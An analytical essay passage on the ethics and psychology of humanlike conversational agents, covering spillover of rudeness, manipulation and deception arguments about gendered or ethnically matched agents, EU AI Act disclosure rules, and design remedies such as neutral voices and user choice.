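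The same review discusses a four-week randomised trial and a year-long survey that raise the opposite concern, that companions weaken social skills or replace human company. Neither compared the companion with an activity without AI. The six-week study shares this weakness, because its comparison group did nothing and so also missed whatever benefit people get from any new activity or from a researcher's interest in them.

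The evidence on children's manners is only anecdotal. In The National's *The surprising reasons that chatbots deserve our respect* (2022), a child development psychologist worries that her young children are abrupt with chatbots, and makes them say please and thank you. Her concern is reasonable, because an assistant that responds equally well to rude and polite requests may teach a child that manners make no difference. But children also learn early that different people expect different manners, and a child who is rude to a smart speaker may never speak that way to a grandparent. No experiment seems to have compared how children speak to people after using an assistant that requires politeness and one that does not.

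Correlations between rudeness to machines and rudeness to people do not settle the question either. Lima and Morisseau describe a 2018 study in which Strait and colleagues found that Twitter users who were abusive towards robots were also more often abusive in their other tweets. Strait and colleagues attributed this to existing antisocial tendencies, which would lead someone to abuse both robots and people without any habit carrying over from one to the other.

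### Do people become more like robots?

In August 2026 several news stories reported a different kind of spillover. The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* said researchers had "found" that humanlike service robots can change how customers see themselves. In the paper, published in the journal *AI & Society*, Ozturkcan and colleagues call the result "robotoid humanness".

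The proposed mechanism starts with mirroring, the tendency to copy the gestures and speech of whoever one is talking to. A service robot imitates people, and customers imitate the robot. If the robot responds best to short, predictable requests, customers will learn to make them, and the robot's software will adapt to those customers. After enough repetition, customers may come to see themselves as the simpler people the robot handles best.

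Ozturkcan and colleagues did not test whether habits formed with agents carry over to other people. Nield (2026), in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*, states that their paper is entirely theoretical and involved no tests on people. The first part of the mechanism, adapting to a machine, is familiar to anyone who has said "billing" slowly and clearly to a telephone menu. Spillover would mean then speaking that way to a human cashier, and whether anyone does so remains a guess.

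### Whitby, Dix and Thimbleby on robot abuse

In *Sometimes it's hard to be a robot* (2008), Whitby asked whether it is acceptable to treat humanlike artefacts in ways that would be wrong if they were human. If it is, he asked how much sexual or violent abuse society should allow before censuring the abuser, and whether designers may try to prevent abuse through design. He wanted professional bodies to answer these questions urgently in their codes of conduct because he feared that people who are violent towards humanlike machines would become less troubled by violence towards humans.

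De Angeli notes that critics of violent video games make the same disputed argument. Lima and Morisseau write that later research has largely reassessed the harm such games do. Many studies link violent games to aggressive thoughts and behaviour, but other factors predict real violence far better. Lima and Morisseau also cite evidence that sexist content in games influences players' attitudes. The comparison with games therefore supports UNESCO's worry about opinions of women more than it supports Whitby's worry about violence.

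Games may also be a poor guide to assistants. Someone who shoots a character in a game will probably never have the chance or the wish to shoot a person, but a user who snaps at an assistant can snap at a colleague in the same words a minute later, so rudeness can carry over more easily. Still, games show that people can keep separate rules for a setting they know is unreal, as Jabberwacky's users perhaps did.

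Nobody seems to have measured whether abusing an agent makes people more abusive to humans in daily life. The psychologists, philosophers and journalists who fear that it does are reasoning from games, or from the idea that practice forms habits. Bentley University quotes Brahnam as saying of abusing agents, "I think it lends itself to real world abuse", but this is her expert opinion, not one of her findings. BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* explains that desensitisation is hard to study because researchers can rarely connect a long-term change in behaviour to one cause. Researchers would also need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation.

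In *Response to "Sometimes it's hard to be a robot"* (2008), Dix distinguished between the person, the robot, other people and the robot's designer. He observed that most of Whitby's argument concerns whether the person's treatment of the robot harms other people. As De Angeli summarises him, Dix drew on the Christian command to love one's neighbour and asked what good, as well as what harm, agents might do. An artificial pet, for example, might teach a child to care for others. Dix argued that if we accept that agents can cultivate good qualities, we should also accept that agents that encourage bad behaviour will damage our moral sense.

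This demand for consistency is fair, and it also applies to enthusiasts for companion chatbots. They cannot easily claim that practising kindness with an agent carries over to people while practising cruelty does not. But if the artificial pet teaches a child only how to look after artificial pets, the parallel gives no reason to fear that abuse of agents will carry over to people.

Thimbleby (2008) thought the discussion relied too much on science fiction, which portrays robots as human when they are machines. According to De Angeli, he dismissed the idea of robot abuse as sentimentalism, since nobody can abuse something that feels nothing. He compared it with seriously damaging abuses of technology, such as those that cause global warming, and saw no pressing need to rewrite professional codes. Some rough treatment is even useful, because engineers learn from testing robots to destruction.

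Whitby was worried about harm to other people, so the charge of sentimentality, which applies to those who pity the robot, does not answer him. Abusing a robot that feels nothing can still prepare someone to abuse a person. Thimbleby's comparison with larger harms is a better reply, because professional bodies have limited time and the damage from robot abuse was, and largely still is, speculative. But so many people now talk to agents every day that evidence of even a small effect would undermine this reply.

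Later philosophers have tried to explain what is wrong with abusing a robot without relying on such evidence. In *How to Use Virtue Ethics for Thinking About the Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Coeckelbergh (2020) uses virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses and forms. This approach can explain the intuition that something is wrong with mistreating a robot even though nobody is harmed. Sparrow, in *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, imagines a man with two robot butlers, one black and one white. He is always considerate to the white one, but he orders the black one about and often swears at it. Most people would think badly of him without knowing how he treats his neighbours. But they would be judging a prejudice he presumably had before he bought the butlers, so the example gives no reason to think that the butlers made him worse.

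## Is it wrong to design an agent that draws out such responses?

The man with the two robot butlers is responsible for how he treats them, but their designers chose to make one black and the other white. Designers can also know more than users about the responses an agent draws out. The laptop user heard only one voice, while the company that made the assistant could have compared the reactions of thousands of customers.

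Ethicists have not settled whether designing such an agent is wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 ethical studies of human-like chatbots. The studies focused mostly on risks, but together they did not support a general verdict for or against human-like design. Critics can accuse a designer of manipulating users, deceiving them or profiting from a stereotype, and a designer may be guilty of only one of these.

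### The argument from manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. They contrast it with persuasion, which openly offers people reasons or incentives, and with coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Unlike someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint, a victim of manipulation doesn't know exactly why they acted as they did, and so loses some of what Susser and colleagues call authorship of the decision.

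Applied to conversational agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some social cues influence users' decisions without the users noticing.
2. To influence a decision on purpose, in a way the person is unaware of and could not easily become aware of, is to manipulate them.
3. Manipulating people wrongs them, even if they end up no worse off.
4. Therefore, a designer who uses such cues on purpose to influence users' decisions wrongs them.

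The evidence that users don't notice these cues is weaker than many writers assume, but suppose that they sometimes don't. Susser and colleagues give an example of manipulation that harms no one. A person who loves martinis but worries about their weight plans an evening of drinking, though they agree it is a bad idea. Friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. The friends have helped the person do what they thought best, yet the person would feel manipulated on finding out.

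Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can be justified, for example to rescue a kidnapping victim, but they think it still does a real harm that its benefits have to outweigh. Philosophers call such a wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but does not always rule it out.

Nobody is aware of everything that influences them, so the argument might seem to rule out every pleasant voice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this difficulty by asking whether a government that prints gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that it need not, because smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had paid for the pictures in the hope of turning smokers into drinkers.

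This reply greatly narrows the argument. Users can guess that a company picked a pleasant voice because customers like pleasant voices, even if they never notice the voice affecting them. They are unlikely to guess that an online shop picked a salesperson's face to suit their surname and postcode. So a mindless response is not enough to show manipulation in this sense. The company must also be doing something users would not expect. Susser and colleagues add that manipulation is more worrying the more closely it targets the individual, which also counts against the shop.

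But nobody at the shop decided to match faces to customers, and Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses an algorithm much like the shop's, which tries out versions of a website and keeps whatever increases purchases. One could say that such software manipulates people unintentionally, that it only does something resembling manipulation, or that its designers manipulate people by not taking enough care. Blaming the designers seems right here, because the shop's managers knew that the software would use whatever worked and didn't check what that was.

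### Must manipulation be hidden?

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be fully open. In one example, Zaire, a marketing expert about to turn 30, keeps seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how and why advertisers are targeting her and does her best to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. The subscriber who knowingly kept paying a chatbot's owner out of guilt is in a similar position.

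Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it. Whether a company has manipulated somebody would then depend on how alert that person was. Klenk fears that governments would then teach the public to be more alert, which is easier than restraining companies.

Susser and colleagues argue that when people know they are being pressured through guilt or temptation, the pressure coerces them if they cannot resist it, and otherwise those who give in have simply acted on a bad reason. Neither description fits the subscriber well. A sad message from a chatbot is hardly coercion, and the second description leaves out that the company supplied the bad reason to keep the fee.

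Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates a person by trying to get them to do something without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do it. This definition covers both the subscriber and the shop. It also covers parents who get small children to do things by whatever means work. Klenk accepts this and says that manipulation in this sense is often permissible. The wider definition includes the cases that the narrow one misses, but it no longer supports the claim that manipulating people wrongs them.

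It may be better to do without the word "manipulation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong in itself and holds that the wrong always lies in infringing some other right. Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence prompts the accusation of manipulation and whether that feature is objectionable. The subscriber and the shop's customers can both complain that a company swayed their decision in its own favour by using something irrelevant to the choice. Hiding the influence makes this worse, because people can't argue with an influence they don't know about. But the subscriber's case suggests that revealing it doesn't always make it acceptable.

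### The argument from deception

A designer who hides nothing about their methods may still face the charge that the agent itself is a kind of lie. The business law professor Lim (2026), in *The dangerous illusion that AI understands, thinks and cares*, calls deception the foremost ethical concern about treating AI systems as humanlike. The argument has five steps:

1. An agent with a woman's voice, a Korean face or a message about feeling sad implies that it has a gender, an ethnicity or feelings.
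2. It has none of these.
3. To imply something one knows to be false, in order to influence people, is to deceive them.
4. Deceiving people is wrong without a strong reason.
5. Therefore, designing such an agent is wrong without a strong reason.

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) accept most of this and try to specify how strong the reason must be. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, they sort systems into four levels.

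| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it may be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A robot vacuum cleaner | No deception to justify |
| 1 | Some human features, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that looks up information | Most uses |
| 2 | Goals of its own, without correcting the impression | An exercise coach that says it believes in the user | With a strong reason, such as better health or learning |
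| 3 | Feelings, desires or a lasting self | An agent that tells a suicidal person it would miss them | Rarely, as in life-or-death situations |

The chatbot that says it will be sad to see the subscriber go is at level 3 on this scale, and Babel and colleagues would clearly reject using that level to keep a monthly fee. But the scale measures what an agent claims about its mind, so gender and ethnicity barely affect an agent's level. An agent could have a face chosen to match the customer's ethnicity, say that it is only a machine and then sell the customer a ruinous loan. It would probably rank at level 1, which Babel and colleagues recommend as the standard for most applications.

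The obvious objection is that users know they are dealing with a machine. Babel and colleagues themselves define deception as a deliberate attempt to make people believe something untrue, and users who respond mindlessly have not come to believe that the agent is a person. An actor who plays a surgeon does not deceive the audience, and a Korean face on an agent may be no more deceptive than a drawing of a Korean character. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, similarly describes speaking machines' illusions in terms of stage magic and performance. Roberts, a researcher quoted in Neuroscience News, says people enjoy make-believe friendships with AI characters while knowing that little is morally at stake.

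This objection succeeds against the charge that a female voice is a lie in itself, but people who know that an agent is a machine can still be wrong about much else. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* distinguishes between a robot misrepresenting the outside world, suggesting that it has an ability or inner state it lacks, and concealing one it has. Danaher argues that the second, which is what critics of human-like agents usually complain about, is not best thought of as deception. But the shop's software conceals something. Customers know that no Korean salesperson exists, but not that the software has learned which faces work on people with names like theirs.

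The comparison with theatre also fails once an agent gives advice, because an actor who plays a surgeon does not treat the audience. Roberts warns that AI characters talk about real events and may persuade people of falsehoods, because they seem friendly and convincing even when they are unreliable.

An agent's face can also mislead people about the company behind it. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture so that religious voters will think he is like them. Similarly, a Black customer who sees a Black adviser may infer that the company had Black customers in mind, or that Black people helped to build the service. If the company only changed the picture, that inference is false, even though the customer never mistook the agent for a person.

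Babel and colleagues cite Beatrice Marchegiani's argument that users misapply social norms to conversational AI, sometimes even when they know it is a chatbot. Someone who keeps feeling guilty towards a program while believing nothing false about it has not been deceived. The case for deception is stronger when the company doesn't disclose that the agent is an AI, which Marchegiani considers a threat to users' autonomy in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (2024). Her concern about autonomy still applies when users aren't deceived, because the agent can influence them without lying.

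### The argument from complicity

Both arguments so far concern wrongs to the user, who might consent to them. Somebody may also say that a company which gives its assistant an obliging female voice wrongs women, and then the user's consent is beside the point:

1. Some agents work or sell better because of a stereotype about women or an ethnic group.
2. A designer who gives an agent that identity for this reason profits from the stereotype.
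3. The agent presents the stereotype to everyone who uses it, which helps to keep it alive.
4. It is wrong to profit from a demeaning stereotype and help to keep it alive, even if no user is harmed.
5. Therefore, designing such an agent is wrong.

Designers face a dilemma, according to Jurgis Karpus, a philosopher at LMU Munich who worked on the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with gendered AI partners. In the university's news release *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), he says that human-like features "can foster cooperation between people and AI" but also risk importing and reinforcing people's existing gender biases.

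For gender, the dilemma may be worse than Karpus suggests. Because participants in the experiment expected female-labelled partners to cooperate, they both cooperated with them and exploited them more often. A designer who makes an agent female to get more cooperation can't easily avoid more exploitation too.

The dilemma may not apply to every human-like feature. The experiment varied the partners' labels and did not test whether a more human-like agent gets more cooperation. A designer might get more cooperation by using human-like cues that carry less of a stereotype, such as remembering what the user said earlier.

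Defenders of female-voiced assistants can reply that there is little evidence of spillover and that the stereotype is much older than the assistants. They can add that the company did not create its customers' preference, and that a competitor would satisfy it if the company refused.

But people can object to somebody profiting from an insult even if it has no further effects. Imagine a joke shop that sells masks caricaturing an ethnic minority to customers who already find such things funny. The masks change nobody's mind, and the customers could buy them elsewhere. Members of the minority could still reasonably complain that the shop makes money by treating them as a joke.

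An assistant that flirts with users who call it a bitch is open to much the same complaint. A calm female voice reading out directions is not obviously open to it, since users may like the voice for reasons unrelated to obedience. The expectation that women cooperate is exaggerated but hardly insulting. To condemn these more ordinary agents, critics need evidence that the agents affect how people treat women, and there is very little so far.

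### What can be said for social cues

Social cues may make an agent easier to use. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked people to find their embassy on a map using directions from a chatbot, which was either warm and encouraging or brief and businesslike. People were more satisfied with the friendly version and completed the task more often with it.

However, a third group, which had no chatbot and only written directions shown one step at a time, did best. The friendly version also repeated instructions when people seemed confused, which would help in any tone. The experiment is therefore a reason to prefer a patient chatbot to a curt one, but not necessarily to make it seem human, or to use a chatbot where a list of directions would do. Ferrario and colleagues mention a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein in which human-like cues in text chatbots had a small positive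 effect on users' social responses, including trust. If the effect is usually small, a designer usually gives up little by leaving a cue out, though a small effect on each of a million customers can still be worth a lot to a company.

Another defence is that designers can't avoid social cues. A voice must have some pitch and accent, and even plain text may strike readers as slightly masculine. Defenders of nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, similarly argue that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level.

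The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of two rivals for a job who are riding a crowded underground train. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that does not entitle one rival to shove the other out just before the door closes. Likewise, an assistant must have some voice, but that does not entitle a company to pick whichever voice makes each customer least careful. The need for some voice does excuse a designer who picks one because it is easy to understand. No one can reasonably blame that designer merely because the voice also has a gender.

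Users often choose an agent's voice or appearance themselves, which partly answers the complaint that somebody influenced them in secret. But a person can know which voice they picked without knowing that it will make them trust the assistant's medical advice. The user's choice also doesn't help the women or minorities whom a stereotype demeans.

Some philosophers think that critics exaggerate what is wrong with such influence. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation leaves people able to make their own choices, and that it is a common and often valuable part of human life, especially courtship. Shlomo Cohen points out that people constantly use non-rational influence to put each other at ease. These are good reasons not to object when a chatbot greets a nervous user warmly, but weaker reasons to accept a company's sales technique, because people can usually influence each other in courtship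 and small talk, while a customer can't get a lower price by being charming to the software.

The defence is strongest in medicine. A patient who distrusts hospitals may miss life-saving treatment, and an agent that seems to come from their own community might persuade them to accept it. In the studies that Ferrario and colleagues reviewed, ethicists cautiously claimed that human-like chatbots had benefits, including more openness to care and wider access to it. But a patient's distrust may be justified. If a hospital has treated Black patients badly and puts a Black face on its chatbot without changing anything else, the face removes distrust that still protects those patients.

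### Three matched agents

To see how these arguments apply, suppose that a Black man with high blood pressure has stopped going to his clinic because the doctors there dismissed his concerns. Suppose also that he is somewhat more likely to follow an agent's advice if the agent looks and sounds Black, although experiments have had mixed results on whether ethnic matching has this effect.

In one version of the story, the clinic offers him a health adviser on his phone. The clinic asks whether he would like one that looks like him, and explains that some people find advice easier to accept that way and that the advice will be the same whichever he chooses. He says yes, and the adviser persuades him to have a check-up. In a second version, the clinic guesses his ethnicity from its records and gives him the same adviser without telling him. In a third, a lender matches its sales agent to him,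 also without telling him, and he takes out a loan that he would have refused from an agent that didn't look like him.

The psychological mechanism is the same in each case. To help distinguish the cases, we can ask whether the user would still respond this way if told how the agent draws out the response, whose interest the response serves, and whether it demeans anyone else.

"Survive" has to mean that he would still approve of the response, not just still have it. People who knew that a computer's praise was random liked the program as much as people who thought the praise was accurate. Zaire began to doubt her decision even though she knew all about the advertisers. A response may persist after disclosure simply because the cue is strong.

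| Case | Would he approve once told? | Whose interest does it serve? | Does it demean anybody else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health adviser, with consent | Yes, since he agreed to it | His | Probably not |
| Health adviser, in secret | Perhaps, though many patients might not | His | Probably not |
| Loan | Perhaps not | Mainly the lender's | Probably not |

The tests give different results for the secret health adviser. It serves the user's interest as well as the open adviser does, because he gets the same check-up. But Susser and colleagues would still say it manipulates him, even if he later approved, just as the friends manipulated the martini drinker.

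Gorin's examples suggest that secrecy is not all that matters. In one, a doctor tells a 90-year-old woman that 10 per cent of patients die after a treatment, instead of saying that 90 per cent survive, so that she will refuse it and leave it for somebody younger. In another, a doctor uses the same tactic to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that fits her considered judgement. Both doctors hide the tactic, but only the first works against what the patient wants. If the man with high blood pressure wants to stay healthy, the clinic is more like the second doctor.

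But the clinic has less excuse than that doctor. A severely depressed patient may be unable to benefit from a frank discussion, whereas the clinic could have asked the man what he wanted. Even where manipulation would be justified, an honest method seems better if one is available. The secret could also come out, and the patients whom matching is supposed to help are the ones most at risk of being driven away. A man who already distrusted the clinic would learn that it had looked up his race and used it to influence him, and he might never go back.

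In the loan case, the tests can disagree the other way round. Suppose the lender explains the match in advance and the man says he doesn't mind, because he would rather deal with somebody who looks like him. The influence is no longer hidden, so by Susser and colleagues' definition the lender is not manipulating him. He may still be paying 30 per cent interest when a credit union would have charged him 10. By Klenk's definition, the lender manipulates him whether or not it explains the match, because it doesn't care whether the face shows him any reason to borrow.

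A loan might also be good for him, for example if it replaced a more expensive one. Judging the match itself requires looking at the borrowers who would have refused the same terms from an agent with a different face. Some of them may have refused out of distrust and missed a good offer. Others would have refused because the terms were bad, and the matched face is just as effective at persuading them.

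The relationship between the two parties also matters. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong because it violates the terms of a particular relationship. People expect some charm from a seller and can be on their guard, but they expect a clinic to be on their side. On this view, the clinic's secret match may be the greater breach of trust, although the lender's match is likely to cost the man more.

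The third test is needed, although none of the three cases clearly demeans anybody else. Suppose a white patient at the same clinic refuses to take medical advice from Black people and asks for a white adviser. He knows why he wants one and thinks he is right, and the adviser persuades him to have a check-up he needs. His response survives disclosure and serves his interest, but the clinic has still adapted its service to the belief that a Black person's advice is worth less.

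The clinic might reasonably agree to his request anyway, since he needs the check-up and no Black nurse loses any work. But he is asking because he thinks Black people are inferior, whereas the Black patient wants to avoid being brushed off again. A white patient might also ask for a white adviser for a harmless reason, such as finding a familiar accent easier to follow. The clinic sees only a ticked box, so it cannot grant the requests made for good reasons without also granting those made for bad ones.

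## Which remedies in design and law work?

Lawmakers have mostly relied on disclosure rules, which require companies to tell users that an agent is a machine. Designers have tried more varied remedies, including voices that sound neither male nor female and agents that object to abuse. Researchers have rarely tested whether any of these remedies stops users from responding in ways they would disown. Most of the evidence is about related questions, such as whether people still hear a gender in the gender-neutral voices.

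### Telling users that it is a machine

Disclosure corrects a false belief. Someone who thinks a human recruiter is messaging them can reconsider what to reveal once they learn that it is software.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*). The duty covers systems built for a genuine two-way exchange. It also binds companies outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. Providers can skip the notice when the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, but the Commission wants this exception interpreted narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Only a separate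 duty, to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, had a grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026.

The Commission has also issued guidelines on what counts as disclosure. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that calling the system an "assistant" is not enough, nor is a general banner on the website or a line in the terms and conditions. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, said that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By November, the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

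A notice that the assistant is software would not help the laptop user, who already knows this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Bazazi and colleagues, participants could see which partners were AI, and they still cooperated more with the AIs labelled female. Filler words still made truck drivers more responsive after the platform's chatbot had disclosed that it was a chatbot. If such responses are mindless, a notice only repeats what users already know but don't apply.

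Students in the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues felt slightly less close to a partner they believed was an AI. Disclosure may therefore weaken attachment more than it weakens stereotypes. That is a small loss for people who benefit from feeling close to an agent, but it helps people whom a company would exploit through that closeness.

A reminder might briefly restore attention if it came at the right moment, such as just before the user rates an answer. Article 50 requires a notice only at the first interaction, which could be months earlier. A more useful notice would give users information they lack, for instance that people tend to rate this assistant's technical answers lower when it has a female voice.

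Even an accurate notice of this kind could make most listeners' ratings less accurate. Suppose again that one listener in four marks a female voice two points too low and the rest ignore the voice's gender, so that the average penalty is half a point. If everyone reads the notice and adds half a point, the average penalty disappears. But three-quarters of the listeners now mark the voice half a point too high, and the biased quarter still mark it a point and a half too low.

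### Voices that sound neither male nor female

If a cue triggers the response, removing the cue should prevent it. For a voice, that partly means adjusting the acoustics. Mooshammer and Etzrodt explain that men usually speak at a pitch of about 100 to 120 hertz and women at about 200 to 220, and that voices between roughly 145 and 165 can sound ambiguous in gender. Vocal tract resonances also matter, because men's vocal tracts are longer on average.

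Mooshammer and Etzrodt adjusted both features of a synthetic Google voice to make male, female and ambiguous versions of an assistant called Kim, a unisex name in German. Each of 343 German-speaking participants heard one version give a short fact about aeroplanes, love or penguins.

The ambiguous voice weakened the gender cue but did not remove it. Participants rated the voice close to the middle of a five-point scale on average (2.82), but only 20 per cent chose the midpoint, while 46 per cent heard it as at least somewhat male and 34 per cent as at least somewhat female. Some of the 20 per cent may have been unsure, because the midpoint was labelled "neither/I cannot judge". Most of those who heard a gender chose "rather male" or "rather female", whereas about 90 per cent of those who heard the clearly male or female voice chose an end of the scale.

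Other attempts have had similar results. Mooshammer and Etzrodt report that only half of 4,500 people rated Q, a voice designed to be genderless, as ambiguous. In another study, 64 per cent of 50 people thought the robot Pepper was male when it spoke in a voice meant to be ambiguous.

People may assign a gender to a gender-neutral agent based on other clues. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see faces of mixed Asian and white appearance as Asian against a Chinese background, and as white against an American one. Similarly, an agent's topic, name and job may suggest a gender for its voice. Without those clues, people may assume the agent is male, as they tend to with chatbots. Their language may also require them to pick a gendered pronoun.

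The evidence that the topic gives a voice its gender is weak, however. The topic Kim talked about had no significant effect on how people heard the ambiguous voice, although only 113 people heard it, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. How male or female each participant thought the topic was did predict the gender they heard. Mooshammer and Etzrodt take this to mean that the topic influenced how people heard the voice. But a participant who heard Kim as a woman talking about penguins may have decided afterwards that penguins were a slightly feminine subject.

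The same experiment gives a rough idea of whether ambiguity reduces stereotyping. In line with the stereotype, participants rated the female voice higher than the male one on expressive traits such as empathy (2.47 against 2.05 out of five), and the ambiguous voice fell in between at 2.28. On stereotypically male traits such as assertiveness, the male and female voices scored almost the same, but the ambiguous voice scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower than the female one. Making a voice ambiguous may therefore weaken one stereotype but also make the assistant seem less capable.

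Ethnic cues are no easier to remove. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite research in which listeners heard two newer Siri voices as Black or white in almost equal numbers, but mostly heard the older voices as white. A company that gives no thought to ethnicity may therefore end up with a voice that people hear as white. Using text alone avoids this, but makes the agent harder to use for people who can't read easily or need their hands free.

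Companies have also tried to remove gender by describing the agent differently. *Alexa, Google, Siri*, a 2021 paper on assistants' pronouns, reports that Apple tells developers not to call Siri "he" or "she", that Google advises against giving its Assistant's applications a gender, and that the assistants themselves claim to have none. Google acknowledged that users would probably project human features onto neutral designs anyway. Such instructions are easy to issue, but users who hear a woman's voice every day have little reason to be influenced by guidelines they have never read.

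### Attachment and neutral faces

Neutral agents may also be less popular. In *Hey Siri, I Love You*, Ashley Martin and Malia Mason report five studies (combined sample 10,781) in which people felt more attached to technology that had a gender. They analysed Amazon reviews of robot vacuum cleaners and asked people how attached they felt to male, female and genderless versions of a voice assistant and a self-driving car. Participants also said they would be less likely to buy the genderless assistant (Reese, *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?*, 2023).

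Martin and Mason think that giving a product a gender makes it seem more human because people then attribute stereotypically male or female traits to it. Participants said that male assistants "got things done" and called female ones "helpful". If this is right, the stereotype helps produce the attachment, so a designer can't easily remove the stereotype and keep the attachment. Gender also raised attachment more than other social categories such as age did, according to *Hey Siri, I Love You*, Columbia Business School's summary of the research. The car was called Miuu because the name sounded neutral, but participants still called it "he" or "she".

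Companies bear most of this cost. Attachment may make a product more pleasant to own, but it can also make users less careful about security or slower to cancel a subscription. The studies also relied on what people said they felt and would buy. The reviews are particularly hard to interpret, because people who already love their vacuum cleaner are more likely to call it "she".

In a more recent test, *The design of neutrality*, Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) showed nine computer-generated faces to 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people, who believed they were giving feedback on a new virtual assistant. Three of the faces looked masculine, three feminine and three neutral. Participants rated how likeable, assertive and caring each face seemed, and whether they would want to interact with it.

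The faces' gender made no significant difference to any of these ratings, so the neutral faces had no measurable stereotype to reduce. But there were only three faces of each kind, and Reina and colleagues' analysis rightly accounted for variation between individual faces, so it could reliably detect only a large difference between the masculine, feminine and neutral faces.

Neutral faces did not especially appeal to non-binary participants either. These participants rated every kind of avatar lower than the men and women did. Their average willingness to interact was 2.8 out of 7, compared with 4.2 among women and 4.5 among men. Reina and colleagues conclude that designers should offer a more diverse range of genders instead of searching for a neutral one, and should involve people of different genders in the design. That may be good advice, but the experiment didn't test it, since participants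 didn't get to choose from a range.

### Letting users choose

In 2021, Apple stopped giving new English-speaking users a female Siri by default and asked them to pick a voice instead. Letting users choose accommodates people who have good reasons for a preference, such as the woman in Pakistan who would discuss her health only with a chatbot she thought was female. It also means one company no longer decides for millions of households that an assistant is a woman.

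However, users bring their own stereotypes to the choice of voice. Reina and colleagues describe a study in which 198 people in Singapore were more comfortable with a masculine-looking robot as a security guard and a feminine-looking one as a cleaner. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite evidence that people trust male assistants more at work and female ones more at home. If users can choose a different voice for each task, many may pick a male voice for taxes and a female voice for shopping lists, which would follow the stereotype more closely than a single female voice for everything did.

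Claudy and colleagues found that some people correct for the stereotype when they choose. Reina and colleagues mention a study in which nurses and counsellors relied less on gendered expectations about robots in their own line of work, and other people may do the same. Choice probably works best for people who already know the job well and have thought about who can do it.

A company could instead assign voices at random and let users change them. This would stop the default from linking one gender to the role of assistant, and it would inconvenience users little if the voice was easy to change. Alternating between voices might do more for the laptop user, whose problem was having heard only one. After a month, they could compare equally good answers in both voices. They might also find the changes irritating, and no published study seems to have tested whether alternating reduces bias.

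### Agents that contradict the stereotype

Martin, one of the researchers behind the attachment studies, suggests making a male robot that helps with nursing or a female one that does calculations, so that repeated exposure to exceptions weakens the association between a gender and a role.

Robots that challenge stereotypes may be least persuasive to the people whose views most need changing. Reina and colleagues describe an experiment by Galatolo and colleagues in which 400 people watched male or female humanoid robots discuss the shortage of women in science or how few fathers take parental leave. People generally found the male robots more credible. They also found female robots less credible when those robots challenged stereotypes about women, and this effect was strongest among men. The robot that expressed feminist views to schoolchildren had more success, at least with the boys.

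Explicit rebuttals have also had mixed results. In *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, more than 1,200 Americans each read ten short exchanges in the style of social media posts. For some, five of the exchanges began with a stereotype about women, such as that they are bad at science, followed by a ChatGPT-written reply that either gave facts against the stereotype or pointed out that people of any gender can have the trait. Participants then took an Implicit Association Test, which measures whether people sort words faster when women share a key with family and men with careers than when the pairing is reversed.

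The replies reduced bias very little overall. Some older men showed less implicit bias after reading them, but younger participants, especially women, showed more. One possible reason for the increase is that readers have to read the stereotype to follow the rebuttal. But comparing two kinds of reply across several age and gender groups makes chance patterns more likely, so the increase among young women needs to be replicated. People were also poor at predicting which replies would work, so a company can't determine what works by asking users whether they like the agent's approach.

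In *Who is responsible?* (2025), Stedtler and Leventi argue that designers should sometimes "embrace the glitch", interrupting familiar patterns of behaviour instead of always keeping the interaction smooth. This fits the theory of mindlessness, since an interruption can make people notice a category they were using without thinking. But Stedtler and Leventi also note that journalists have called a malfunctioning Alexa "hysterical". If people blame a female agent's faults on its sex, some glitches will strengthen the stereotype.

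### Agents that object to abuse

An agent that rejects sexist abuse no longer portrays a woman who puts up with it. Its refusal to play along may also discourage the user, although someone who insults a chatbot for fun may enjoy the reaction.

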